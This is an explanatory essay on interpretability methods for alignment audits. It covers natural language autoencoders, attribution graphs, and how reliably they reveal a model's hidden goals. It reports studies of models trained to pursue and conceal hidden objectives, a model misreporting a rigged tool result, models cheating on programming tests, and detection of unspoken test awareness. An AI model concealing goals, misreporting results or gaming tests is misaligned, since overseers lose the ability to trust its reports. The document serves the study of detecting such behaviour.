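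A more direct test is whether an explanation predicts what the model does on other inputs. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and had them explain their answers. Other models then predicted each model's answer for a similar case, with and without seeing the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

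(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Raising accuracy from 70% to 79% would score 0.3. The 18 models scored between 0.11 and 0.37, so their explanations were informative on average. But 5–15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

In one of these failures, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the genders were swapped, it chose to swerve. The second choice contradicts the stated principle, but a rule of sparing women fits both choices.

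Some of the other failures may be chance variation, because each model answered each question only once. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can give different answers and explanations for the same input, and that small changes in spacing or punctuation can also affect its output. Repeating the original question would show how much disagreement to expect when nothing has changed.

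Other recent work uses consistency differently. *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026) tests whether one model's written reasoning leads other models to the same answer. However, a convincing argument can lead several models to the same answer without describing how the first one reached it. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trains a model so that its descriptions of its own behaviour match what it does in other contexts. After such training, the match is weaker evidence that the model can describe behaviour the training didn't cover.

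### Turning an activation into text and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces text from a model's internal activity instead of asking the model for its reasons. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) introduced the method. An NLA uses two networks that start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a single activation, the residual stream at one token after one layer, and writes four or five short passages about it. The reconstructor uses only those passages to estimate the activation.

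Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activation:

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here h is the activation, scaled to length 1, z is the text and AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

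FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the mean activation. Always guessing the mean scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. If guessing the mean gave an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error was 0.15, the FVE would be 0.7. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6–0.8.

This objective doesn't require readable English, so the researchers first train both networks on summaries that Claude wrote of the text before each token, which gives an FVE of 0.3–0.4. During reinforcement learning, they penalise the verbalizer for drifting too far from that starting point. Paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French lowers the FVE only slightly, which suggests that the reconstructor relies mainly on their meaning rather than on a hidden code in the wording.

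### Why training tolerates contradictions

The training objective scores each activation separately, so it does not directly penalize contradictions between explanations. If the verbalizer names one king at one token and a different king at the next, training discourages the conflict only if one of the names worsens the reconstruction of its own activation.

An explanation can also contradict itself. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a text that reads "Jonn Hart is a stage name his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell". The explanation gives the man's real name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. All three names are wrong, but each indicates to the reconstructor that the text is giving someone's real name, and two end rather like "Grizzell".

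Contradictory text can earn a higher reward than consistent text. Suppose an activation is (0.71, 0.71), and the reconstructor turns the name "Ellis" into (1, 0) and the name "Scott" into (0, 1). Either name alone gives a squared error of about 0.59. If the text contains both names and the reconstructor outputs the unit vector halfway between the two, the error is almost zero. Something similar may happen in real NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewriting explanations to remove contradictory claims lowered the FVE substantially, so the conflicting claims must have carried some information. Perhaps the activation represented several candidates, and "Ellis or Scott" would have been a fair description of it.

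*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) argues that training never requires an explanation to rule anything out. To test this, Denamganaï used an NLA's own reconstructor to measure which of several texts best matched an activation. The verbalizer's explanation matched better than explanations of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It matched better than versions of itself with one claim changed to something false only 60.2% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from chance with 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points. The experiment also assumes that the verbalizer's original explanation is true, so some comparisons may have been between two false explanations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) similarly argues that the FVE compares vectors, not claims, so a text can contain enough to identify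 an activation and still describe it wrongly.

Lek and colleagues tried a reward that, unlike the usual one, credits an explanation for ruling out possibilities. Suppose an activation could point up, down, left or right. Text that narrows this to left or right is informative, but the average of the two remaining directions is still zero, so the best single guess is no closer than before. Their reconstructor instead receives a noisy copy of the activation and uses the text to remove the noise, which is easier with fewer candidates. Under the new reward, the source text did not support 61–73% of the explanations' claims in three open models, compared with 78–84% under the usual reward.

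### How often the claims are false

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, includes an explanation that attributes "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that doesn't contain it. To measure how common such confabulations are, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the natural language autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extracted the checkable claims from each explanation and judged how specific they were and whether the text supported them.

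Zhang and Turner (2026) report in *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?* that claims about themes were the most reliable (64%), followed by claims about named entities (28%) and details (24%). False claims were usually related to the text's subject. For example, the explanation of a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text didn't mention. Anthropic therefore advises reading explanations for their themes and confirming the findings with other methods.

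The study covers only claims about the text, which is a larger limitation than Haiku 4.5's occasional errors in judging them. Claims about the model's reasoning could be either more or less reliable. A claim that is wrong about the text can also accurately describe the activation, because the model may have represented the text incorrectly.

Lek and colleagues found worse results for the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, where the text did not support 76–93% of claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat with further training, but Zhang and Turner, who trained an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, found that the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning. Zhang and Turner used a smaller model and a different judge, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but neither study suggests that better reconstruction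 makes the claims more accurate.

Zhang and Turner also trained an NLA that started from deliberately false summaries. It reconstructed activations almost as well as the normal NLA, with an FVE of 0.68 against 0.70, even though only 0.7% of its claims were plausible, far fewer than for the normal NLA. This may be because the false summaries still tended to quote the last word correctly, and the passage about the last word matters most for reconstruction.

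The reconstructor gives a weak signal about which claims are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time and found that removing a true claim increased the reconstruction error more, on average, than removing a false one. Removing a false but relevant claim also increased the error more than removing an unrelated one. Both patterns were too noisy to judge individual claims by.

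In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) replaced single claims with false alternatives instead of deleting them. In the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, the reconstruction detectably depended on only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. The real share is probably higher, because in a control the method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time.

### Does repetition make a claim more credible?

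Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often the claims about the final token appeared at the earlier positions. Recurring claims were more likely to be true, and the researchers give them more weight in practice.

Ten explanations that repeat a claim are not ten independent witnesses. Neighbouring activations share much of their content, and the same verbalizer reads them all. If it associates Joseon history with a particular king, it may name him at every token of a text about the dynasty. How much repetition is worth depends on how often false claims recur. The following made-up figures assume that 30% of all claims are true:

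| | Errors seldom recur | Errors often recur |
|---|---|---|
| True claims that recur | 60% | 60% |
| False claims that recur | 20% | 50% |
| Recurring claims that are true | 56% | 34% |

In the second case, repetition raises the chance that a claim is true only from 30% to 34%.

Themes may also explain part of the observed pattern. A text's theme usually stays the same for ten tokens, so claims about it should recur often, and such claims are already more reliable than claims about details. Comparing recurring and one-off claims about details alone would show whether repetition is itself evidence of reliability.

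Training removes some recurring errors but not others. Zhang and Turner added a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed to every starting summary. After the first stage of training, the verbalizer reliably included this claim in every explanation, though it was never true. Reinforcement learning eliminated it in fewer than 100 steps, probably because the sentence took up limited space without helping to distinguish one activation from another. A wrong king who appears only in explanations of texts about the Joseon dynasty does help to distinguish activations, so training puts little pressure on the verbalizer to remove him, and he may recur in explanations throughout such a text.

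Dingeto found errors of this kind in small models trained on synthetic texts whose content was known exactly. In all five standard training runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor came to rely on false wording. Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with one trained separately from the pair. For the affected kinds of claim, the share that the reconstruction depended on fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while the reconstruction still depended on true claims.

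A second, independently trained verbalizer is therefore likely to be a better check than more explanations from the first. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter model can describe the activations of larger models, so the second verbalizer need not be a copy of the model under study. Ideally, it would be trained on different summaries, since two verbalizers trained on the same summaries could make the same mistakes.

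Requiring repetition can also discard true claims. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied versions of Qwen3-8B trained to keep a word secret. Explanations from the start of the model's reply revealed the word far more often than explanations from anywhere else. In another test, the model invented facts after a tool failed, and explanations from anywhere in the invented passage were about equally likely to mention the invention. Requiring repetition would therefore be reasonable for detecting the invented facts but would miss the secret word.

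A lack of contradictions does not show that explanations are accurate either. Bazzani and Mossing rewarded the verbalizer for true claims and penalised false ones. Doing this briefly at the end of training made the claims more accurate, but doing it throughout training made them vague. One text described a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary verbalizer connected the event with both UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the one trained for accuracy throughout described an academic event involving Korean language or culture, probably at a university. The second explanation avoids the conflict by not naming the university. Anyone who counts contradictions should therefore also measure how specific the claims are, or the vaguest explanations will score best.

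## From explained cases to a claim about a model's goals

An alignment audit investigates whether a model has goals or tendencies its developers did not intend. Auditors increasingly use explanations of single outputs as evidence. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that investigations of misbehaviour at Anthropic often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which parts of the context drove its decision. But such an explanation covers only one action, and inferring the model's goals from it takes several steps, each of which adds an assumption.

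Take a model that recommends chocolate for a soup, follows a poem with an unrequested verse about writing the poem, and ends a list of law schools with a reminder to call 911. An auditor might proceed like this:

| What the auditor does | What this assumes |
|---|---|
| Chooses some outputs to explain | The chosen cases resemble the ones left out |
| Explains each output | The explanation names what drove the output, not just what was active at the time |
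| Finds a motive common to the explanations | The motive comes from the model, not from how the auditor grouped or described its components |
| Concludes that the model has that goal | The model acts on the motive in situations nobody has explained |

The last assumption separates a goal from a collection of habits. If one goal and 47 separate habits predict the same 47 behaviours, observing those behaviours can't favour either account, however many of them the auditor explains. Observing a behaviour outside that set can favour one of them. For example, if the goal would produce the behaviour 80% of the time and the habits 4%, seeing it once multiplies the odds of the goal over the habits by 20.

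### A model trained to please reward models

The chocolate, the verse and the 911 reminder come from a real model, which Marks and colleagues built for *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They then trained the Haiku model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

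The other five preferences test whether the model learned a goal or only habits. The model began to act on preferences from this group too, and on new ones that researchers described in the prompt, which memorised habits don't explain well.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used attribution graphs to examine how the goal affected the model's answers. They knew the goal in advance, so their work doesn't show that an auditor could have discovered it this way. They found a feature for the reward-model preferences described in the fictional study. It was active in all 100 short dialogues they tried, but on only one of the same 100 questions without the dialogue formatting.

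A feature that is active in every dialogue can't explain why one answer is odd and another is normal. Its presence suggests that the model keeps this information available, but not that the information affected a particular answer. To test that, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed this feature and several related ones:

| Behaviour | Directly trained? | Main influence in the graph | Effect of suppressing the preference features |
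|---|---|---|---|
| Extra verse after a poem | No | Preference features together with poetry features | Probability falls from about 48% to 12% |
| Reminder to call 911 after the law schools | No | Preference features together with law features | Falls from 42% to 6% of samples |
| Reminder to vote, in the same place | Yes | Preference features together with law features | Falls from 56% to 0% of samples |
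| Chocolate in soup | Yes | Features for recipes, bypassing the preference features | Answer changes to "vegetables" |

The chocolate answer is the exception: the preference features contributed to it only weakly, and most of the influence came from features that are active in ordinary recipes. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that training had also given the model a "hardwired" tendency to mention chocolate. An auditor might report a harmless habit after explaining only this answer, or a general strategy after explaining only the poem, and either explanation could be right about its own case.

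Suppressing the features still changed the chocolate answer. This can be consistent with the graph, because the researchers steered the features in the negative direction, which can do more than cancel their original contribution. Features that did little to produce an answer can still change it if they are pushed far enough the other way.

### Finding the goal without being told

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the same kind of model to an AI auditing agent that did not know the goal. The agent could talk to the model and, in some runs, read its activity with a natural language autoencoder (NLA). The agent succeeded only if its report went beyond listing the model's odd behaviours and established that the model knew they matched documented reward-model preferences.

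Anthropic reports that agents without access to the training data succeeded in 12–15% of runs with an NLA and in less than 3% without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then found text describing this as an example of known reward-model biases.

The NLA mainly helped agents connect odd behaviours they had already seen to a shared motive, which would be the hardest step for an auditor to make from the outputs alone. It did not help them find many more such behaviours. When agents could search the invented documents directly, searching worked well by itself and the NLA added nothing.

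The choice of layer affected whether that connection appeared. The NLA in the experiment read a layer just before the middle of the model. Explanations from NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through often included particular preferences but never reward models. If two auditors examined the same answer using different layers, one could therefore report a motive and the other a list of habits.

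The verbalizer started as a copy of the trained model, so it had absorbed the invented study too. Its text might mention reward models because the activation represents them, or because the verbalizer's own weights make the idea easy to produce. Either would show that the model contains knowledge of the study, but only the first is evidence that the knowledge was active during that answer. Researchers could check by giving activations from the original Claude 3.5 Haiku to the same verbalizer. If the text still mentioned reward models, the mention would have to come from the verbalizer.

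A success rate of 12–15% also measures only how often agents find a goal that exists, not how often they would report one in a model that has none. When hidden goals are rare, even a low rate of false reports can produce more false reports than correct ones. Suppose agents examine 1,000 models, of which 100 have a hidden goal. If they find the goal in 15% of those and wrongly report one in 2% of the rest, they will make 15 correct reports and 18 false ones.

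### A misreported tool result

Researchers gave the model in the auditing game its goal. Auditors of ordinary models don't know whether there is a goal to find. One example comes from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. A user gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the auditors had rigged to return 492. Claude was told in its instructions that it should report results accurately and that the user could not see the tool's output. It reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy.

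Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model had not planned to deceive anyone about the tool's result, and that it registered the mismatch as it answered. The NLA's text referred to deception only at the token where the model gave the misreported answer. Text from earlier tokens indicated that the model had already worked out 491.

An attribution graph supports part of this account. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, before it called the tool. When it answered, these features outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92 that came from the tool's result. This explains why the model wrote 491, but not why it failed to mention 492, because an attribution graph traces only the tokens a model produced.

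The timing of the deception text is suggestive too, but an NLA can miss things that a model represents. One further test would be to make the arithmetic too hard for the model to do without the tool. If the model had simply trusted its own answer earlier, it should now report the tool's number. Another test would be to tell the model that the user can see the tool's output. If the discrepancy then appeared in its answers much more often, concealment would become more plausible.

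In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) re-examined this case and three others in which an NLA seemed to have revealed the cause of a behaviour. They found that a language model could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. The explanations may still be right, but the cases are weak evidence that reading activations reveals motives an auditor would otherwise miss.

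Their main experiment tested this on a larger scale. An AI investigator looked for unexpected behaviours in ordinary conversations, edited the prompts, and measured how often each behaviour still occurred. In one case, a model invented a file name for a tool call, which looks like deception. It did so because of an instruction to reply with "NO other text". Without that instruction, the model pointed out that the file was missing.

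Another AI agent then had to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. It had either the transcript alone or the transcript and one of three tools that read activations, including an NLA. None of the tools improved its predictions for either model studied. For edits that did change the behaviour, the NLA's text almost always described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but explicitly linked them as cause and effect in only 0.6% of cases.

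Bazzani and Mossing ran into a similar problem when they used NLAs to judge whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Performance stopped improving after the first 100 training steps, and their changes to the method did not help. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

These results seem to conflict with the auditing game, where the NLA did help. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a planted goal often shows up as a concept that doesn't belong in the conversation, such as reward models in a discussion of soup. The cause of ordinary behaviour is usually something already in the prompt, so an auditor sees nothing out of place. A goal that emerged gradually during normal training might resemble either case.

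### Good evidence, wrong motive

Marks and colleagues' game had only one hidden objective, so its results may depend on that objective and how they trained it into the model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared auditing tools on 56 models, most of which had behaviours quite different from trying to please reward models. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests, and trained each into four models, using a different method for each model. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then audited every model 16 times with each set of tools.

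An agent that could only chat with the model identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised success to 58.0% by having an auxiliary model write many openings for the audited model to continue as plain text. Tools that read or changed the model's internal activity helped on some models and hurt on others. Among models trained on documents about their behaviour, these tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% when the training against confession was milder, but slightly lowered it when that training was stronger.

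Some tools provided accurate evidence that the agent failed to use. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the known tests. Sparse autoencoder features pointed to the format of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and never found the cheating. Another model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Summaries of its conversations described this directly, but agents wrongly inferred that the motive was sycophancy.

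Evidence can also influence which motives an auditor looks for. Petri is a tool that puts a model through prepared test scenarios, many of them about sabotage. Agents that read Petri's summaries found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for agents that could only chat. But they found a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 for the chat-only agents. Half of the agents that read the summaries used their own questions to test ideas from them, such as self-preservation, which agents without Petri hardly ever raised.

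Sheshadri and colleagues also tried steering models towards honesty, and success fell to 22.3%. The steered models often admitted to misalignment they did not have, and the agents followed these false leads.

Even the successful runs are less conclusive than they appear, because each agent could submit ten predictions and needed only one to be right. This is a reasonable way to compare tools, but in a real audit the other nine predictions would be false claims about the model, and the auditor would not know which of the ten was right.

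### Ten explanations out of forty

Suppose an auditor tries to explain 40 suspicious outputs, succeeds with ten, and finds the same motive in all ten. This success rate is realistic, since Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

The motive found in all ten explained outputs could account for anywhere from 10 to 40 of the outputs, because nobody knows what produced the other 30. Whether those 30 are likely to resemble the ten depends on why the method failed on them. If it failed at random, the ten are a fair sample, but finding no exceptions in ten cases is still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with an exception rate of up to 26%.

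The failures are unlikely to be random. Attribution graphs work badly when the features don't represent the prompt well, as with the scrambled malware request whose graph consisted mostly of error nodes. Suppose the motive produced 20 of the 40 outputs and other mechanisms produced the rest. If the method can explain half of the first group and none of the second, the auditor will get ten explanations that all identify the motive, even though it produced only half of the outputs.

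Expectations can have a similar effect. An auditor decides when an explanation is satisfactory, and may accept one sooner if it fits the suspected motive. Lindsey and colleagues describe their published examples as a biased sample. That is a reasonable warning for a set of case studies, but an audit report also needs the number of attempts, because ten explanations from 12 attempts and ten from 40 support quite different conclusions.

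### One flag in fifty

Combining many explanations of a single transcript creates the opposite problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know how often Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being tested but didn't say so. They chose 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and produced an NLA explanation for each. If any of the 50 explanations indicated awareness of a test, they flagged the whole transcript.

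Under this rule, small error rates add up quickly. If an explanation wrongly mentions testing with probability p, and errors are independent, the chance of flagging a transcript by mistake is

1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰

For an error rate of 1%, this comes to about 39%. That error rate is plausible, because Bazzani and Mossing report a false positive rate of about 1% when they used NLA text to detect a different behaviour, inventing facts.

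The actual figures for ordinary use were much lower. The rule flagged two of 50 real coding transcripts (4%), both about designing evaluations, and less than 1% of ordinary conversations on claude.ai. If errors were independent, a rate of 4% would imply that only about 0.08% of explanations were wrong. But errors probably cluster, because explanations of the same transcript share a topic. If 25 of the 2,500 explanations of the coding transcripts were wrong, and all 25 came from two transcripts, the error rate would be 1%, but the rule would still flag only 4% of the transcripts.

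A low rate in ordinary use also doesn't guarantee a low error rate on tests. The rule flagged 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. If the model had no awareness, independent errors in 0.6% of explanations would produce this figure. That error rate would be far above the one implied by the coding transcripts, but the recognisable format of benchmark problems might lead the verbalizer to mention a benchmark whether or not the model represented one.

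Fraser-Taliente and colleagues address this by changing how strongly the model represents being tested. Steering the model's activity towards that idea produced more flags and steering away from it produced fewer, so the flags do depend on something in the model's activity. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic also tended to reduce flags, but this is weaker evidence because the rewriting also removes the format that could mislead the verbalizer. The researchers recommend using the measure to compare conditions, not to estimate how often the model believes it is being tested.

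The rule can also miss real awareness. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, NLA text revealed awareness in fewer transcripts than the model's own written reasoning did. The responses were thousands of tokens long, and the relevant passage could be short. If only 1% of tokens show awareness, a random sample of 50 will miss all of them about 61% of the time. Requiring at least three flags would reduce false alarms from 39% to 1.4% at a 1% error rate, again assuming independence, but it would miss short passages even more often.

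### Three readings of conflicting cases

When explanations of several cases point to different motives, the method may be unstable, one goal may work through different circuits, or the model may have no single goal. The first possibility is realistic because two settings of the same extraction method can produce circuits with hardly any overlap, and the second because copying circuits with different connections can perform the same function. Research on training supports the third.

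Lindsey's December 2026 update reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a similar result for training on documents intended to make a model less aligned. The training changed the model's results on tests that resembled the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning, and it did not carry over to more realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour. If training often has such local effects, a model could behave as if it had one goal in one setting and a different goal, or none, elsewhere.

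An experiment with Claude Opus 4.6 shows how hard it can be to infer a model's goals. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked the model for a random odd number, but included a formula in its instructions that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. NLA text indicated that the model represented even numbers as rewarded. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in that text, converted it back into an activation, and steered the model with the difference, which made odd answers more common.

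The model also gave even answers more often when the formula offered a larger reward, as a model that seeks reward would. But the behaviour changed with small details of the prompt, and it did not seem to occur on the public version of the interface. The reward information clearly affected the answers in this experiment, but a general goal of seeking reward should produce more consistent behaviour.

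The three readings make different predictions:

| Test | Unstable method | One goal, several circuits | No single goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the same case again with other reasonable settings | Explanations vary as much as they do between cases | Explanations of one case agree better than those of different cases | Explanations of one case agree better than those of different cases |
| Suppress the features thought to represent the goal | Results depend on which extraction supplied the features | The behaviour usually weakens in every case | The behaviour weakens in some cases and not in others |
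| Use the goal to predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations | Could succeed or fail | Predictions succeed | Predictions succeed only in some contexts |

Suppression can't always distinguish the last two readings. If the network stores information about the goal in two places, suppressing one may change nothing, just as removing one of two redundant components left the output unchanged in the small network discussed earlier. Predictions about behaviour avoid this problem because they don't depend on where the network stores the information.

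None of the readings perfectly fits the model trained to please reward models. Its behaviour on untrained preferences and the effects of suppression suggest that it has one goal, but its chocolate answer also relied on a separate habit. An auditor who tried to explain every case by a single motive would have to ignore either the goal or the habit.

### Checks for auditors

The following checks are inferences from these studies, not an established protocol.

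Auditors should choose cases at random from a defined set, such as all coding sessions in a given month, before seeing any explanations. They may also examine the most alarming cases, but should report those separately. For every set, they should report how many cases they tried to explain and how many attempts failed.

They should also extract each explanation more than once, with different settings, corrupted prompts or verbalizers, to see how much explanations of the same case differ.

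If explanations of different cases differ by more than that, the auditor can run a transfer test in both directions, but two circuits can perform the same function without serving a goal. A more informative test of a claim about motives is to suppress the suspected goal features in every case, including cases with normal behaviour, and compare the effect with that of suppressing unrelated features of similar strength.

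The most important check is to predict new behaviour. The auditor should write down what the goal implies the model will do in situations nobody has explained, especially those where a simple habit would lead to a different action, and then run the model. A second person should make predictions from the transcripts alone, as in Karvonen and colleagues' experiment. If both sets of predictions are equally accurate, the explanations added nothing to what the transcripts showed.

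This check also avoids the problem of missing explanations, because testing a prediction doesn't require a circuit. An auditor needs about 59 random cases without an exception to conclude with 95% confidence that exceptions make up less than 5% of cases. If each case needed an explanation and only a quarter of attempts produced one, that would take roughly 236 attempts and leave 177 cases unexplained. The check is also affordable, since Karvonen and colleagues spent about $1–2 on each investigation of 5 to 15 prompt edits.

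Any automatic flag needs a control group that resembles the suspicious cases as closely as possible. For a flag meant to detect awareness of testing, the controls could be real requests written in the style of benchmark problems. Running the whole audit on a model without the suspected goal would show how often the procedure finds a goal that isn't there.

The conclusion should then state the conditions it applies to. For the model in Marks and colleagues' experiment, "it wants to please reward models" is too broad. A more accurate claim would be that in dialogues with a user, the model tends to follow preferences it associates with reward models, including some it was never trained to follow, and that it has a separate habit of recommending chocolate in recipes.
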